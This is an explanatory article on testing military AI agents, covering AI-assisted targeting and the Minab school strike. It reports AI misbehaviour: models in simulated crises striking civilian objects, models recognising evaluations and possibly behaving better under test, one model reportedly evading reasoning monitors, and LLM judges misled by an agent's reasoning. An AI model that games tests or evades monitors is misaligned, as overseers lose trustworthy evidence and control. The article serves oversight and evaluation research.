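In one of the review's five scenarios, an agent maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group. The agent decides which radars and sonars to query, and keeps its notes when one watch of officers hands over to the next. On Monday it might label a distant contact as a fishing boat. Tuesday's watch inherits the label but can't tell whether somebody saw nets or the agent inferred it. The label also affects which sensors the agent queries next, so a mistake could go uncorrected for days. The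 records still show the version that passed its test, so no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory at every handover would restore the tested system, but it would also remove much of the reason for using the agent.

A better remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed the test, and occasionally give both versions the same reports. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so two frozen copies might disagree on 6% of contacts. If the agent at sea disagrees with the frozen copy on 15%, its behaviour has probably shifted, perhaps because it has learned something true about local shipping. To find the cause, testers can remove its notes one at a time and see which removal changes the answer, much as the scout's developers swapped roads for grass.

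In another scenario, an agent that recommends unit movements around a theatre of war proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other reassigns the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts the agent's behaviour by type would file both under "reassign a unit" and might sample only the harmless one.

An officer could still reject the dangerous move, but the agent makes the most recommendations when units are changing fastest, which is when officers have the least time to check them. If officers approve 98 out of 100, either the agent is very good or the officers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject a recommendation and recording why.

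### Ten narrower claims

No documented method can support a broad claim that such a system behaves well. The review therefore derives ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support:

1. The agent has a limited role in a stated context.
2. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final answer looks acceptable.
3. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen.
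4. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.
5. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified.
6. Corrections reach everything the agent has stored, in time to matter.
7. Testers have measured how a team of agents differs from what tests of its members predicted.
8. They can observe the messages between agents.
9. They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread.
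10. They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team.

The third claim looks the most practical because it resembles the scout's safety monitor. A rule that nobody may move a screening unit within six hours of an attack without a colonel's approval would have stopped the dangerous reassignment, but only if somebody had thought of the rule beforehand.

Other claims are much harder to test. A second language model used to judge an agent's plans can be misled by the agent's written reasoning. In one experiment, changing that reasoning while leaving the agent's actions alone raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testing models separately can also be badly misleading. In another experiment, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's requests, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating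 agents had effects smaller than the variation between runs, so a tester couldn't tell whether the design had done anything.

The review has serious limits. It uses public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Its interviewees came through personal contacts. The weaknesses it describes are inferences from descriptions of agents and test methods, not test results. Nobody has tried many of the proposed remedies in command and control.

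The largest gap is human supervision. The review lists it as the eighth assumption but derives no claims about it, because judging it requires experiments with people, and because operators can't learn how far to trust a system until testers have measured how it normally behaves. The Pentagon's main assurance about its agents is that a human stays in charge, so supervision is what a commander would most want to see tested.

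### Agent Network and the Army's new command software

The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and says the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The main contractors named in the announcement are Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company.

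Testers still have a lot to examine, because an agent that shows a commander three options out of thirty strongly influences the decision, even if the commander makes it. There seem to be no public test results. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects, and Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the programme said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The number of agents is likely to grow. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes how the Army's cyber command has already mapped out a whole network-defence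 team of agents.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control software joins up a division's data and uses AI to analyse it. The Army plans to start deploying it across the force in fiscal 2027. The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) has evaluated it at more than ten events with the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions, giving feedback as the software develops. Christopher Nelson, an ATEC officer, told a conference that speed can help rigour if testers start early and share data. But he also said that "evaluating AI is tough", that ATEC had never evaluated a true data layer before, and that asking a language model how it reached an answer only confirms the biases of the user and the model. He asked industry for better ideas, as reported in AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. Because the software kept changing during the events, they can't be counted as repeated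 trials of the version that units will get.

Some tasks this software may do have no correct answer to test against. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the Army War College argues that reliability is a good standard for a model that identifies vehicles, because someone can check what the vehicles are. It works less well for a plan or a prediction of what the enemy intends. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. Pfaff would instead ask whether soldiers and software together notice what matters, explain it sensibly and adapt when they are wrong.

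This is a fair description of what commanders need, but a contractor could claim good "fit" after almost any exercise. Testers can at least check the parts of a plan that can be shown to be right or wrong. For example, a plan that needs 40 lorries of fuel is wrong if the division has only 25, whatever the enemy does.

### Operation Epic Fury

The United States used these tools on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000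 strikes in 38 days. The New York Times describes a narrower role, in which Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*).

These figures show that the software can produce targets quickly, but not how accurate those targets are, because nobody has published how many were wrong.

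On the first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, according to the Associated Press's (2026) reconstruction from video, documents and interviews. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial military inquiry found US forces were probably responsible. The school had been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall, built between 2013 and 2016, separated the two (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and the role of AI was unresolved (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

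Everything about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed sources, and they don't agree:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. Sources also blamed people in Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- In July, three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting software displayed them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises their account.
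- In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline goes too far, since AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon has published no finding. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes.

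These accounts could all be partly true. A database can contain an old entry, software can rank it highly, and a hurried officer can approve it. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target, but this step is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested this check.

If CNN's sources are right, the strike is a tragic example of relying on expired evidence. A record of the compound from before the wall went up would have been correct when it was made. The software apparently warned that the intelligence needed rechecking, but people went ahead without rechecking it to save time. Better image recognition might not have helped. People are most likely to skip a non-binding warning when they are busiest, so someone has to decide in advance which expired evidence blocks a strike and who may override the block.

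Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could catch some errors, but a checking model that uses the same outdated database may repeat the first model's errors. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses also told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

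### Language models in a simulated war

Simulations let researchers watch a model choose targets without anyone getting hurt. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, acting for countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models chose actions over many turns, and the situation developed in response. The study counted attacks on civilian objects and scored the civilian casualties each model would accept.

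All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns.

The models are old now, nobody had adapted them for military use, and no officer reviewed their choices, so the rates are a poor guide to what Maven or Agent Network would do. Drinkall presents the work as a demonstration of a test method. Still, the scores rose by two-thirds as the crises went on, so a test that stopped after the early turns would have underestimated the harm. Replacing one model with another also changed the number of civilian strikes almost fourfold. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.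 A unit that switches suppliers changes its system more than the scout's developers did by retraining, and it can reuse even less of its old evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

The scout's network may depend on a white post beside each target, but unlike a language model, it can't interpret the post as a sign of a test. If a language model does so and then behaves better than usual, even a well-designed trial will overstate how well it normally behaves.

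Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic says such suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing about tests and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

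An agent might break its rules in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. It would almost certainly break them at least once in a trial of 299 tasks if it couldn't tell it was being tested. But if it recognised 96% of the tasks as tests, it would break the rules in only 0.2% of them and have a 55% chance of a perfect record. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the agent would recognise most of those too.

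The real effect may be much smaller, because a model can suspect a test without acting differently, and one that is equally suspicious in real use may behave equally well there. Researchers can measure the effect by intervening on the model. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. This is one of the clearest examples of how examining a model's internals can reveal a fault hidden by good test scores.

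Testers without access to the model's internals can make their tests harder to recognise by replaying real message traffic, including the typing errors and the hours when nothing happens. They can also check a sample of the agent's real work as closely as they check its work in tests.

Armies rehearse constantly and try to make exercises look real, which makes it harder for a military agent to recognise a test. The resemblance also means that an agent could mistake a real operation for an exercise and recommend a strike, assuming that nobody will get hurt.
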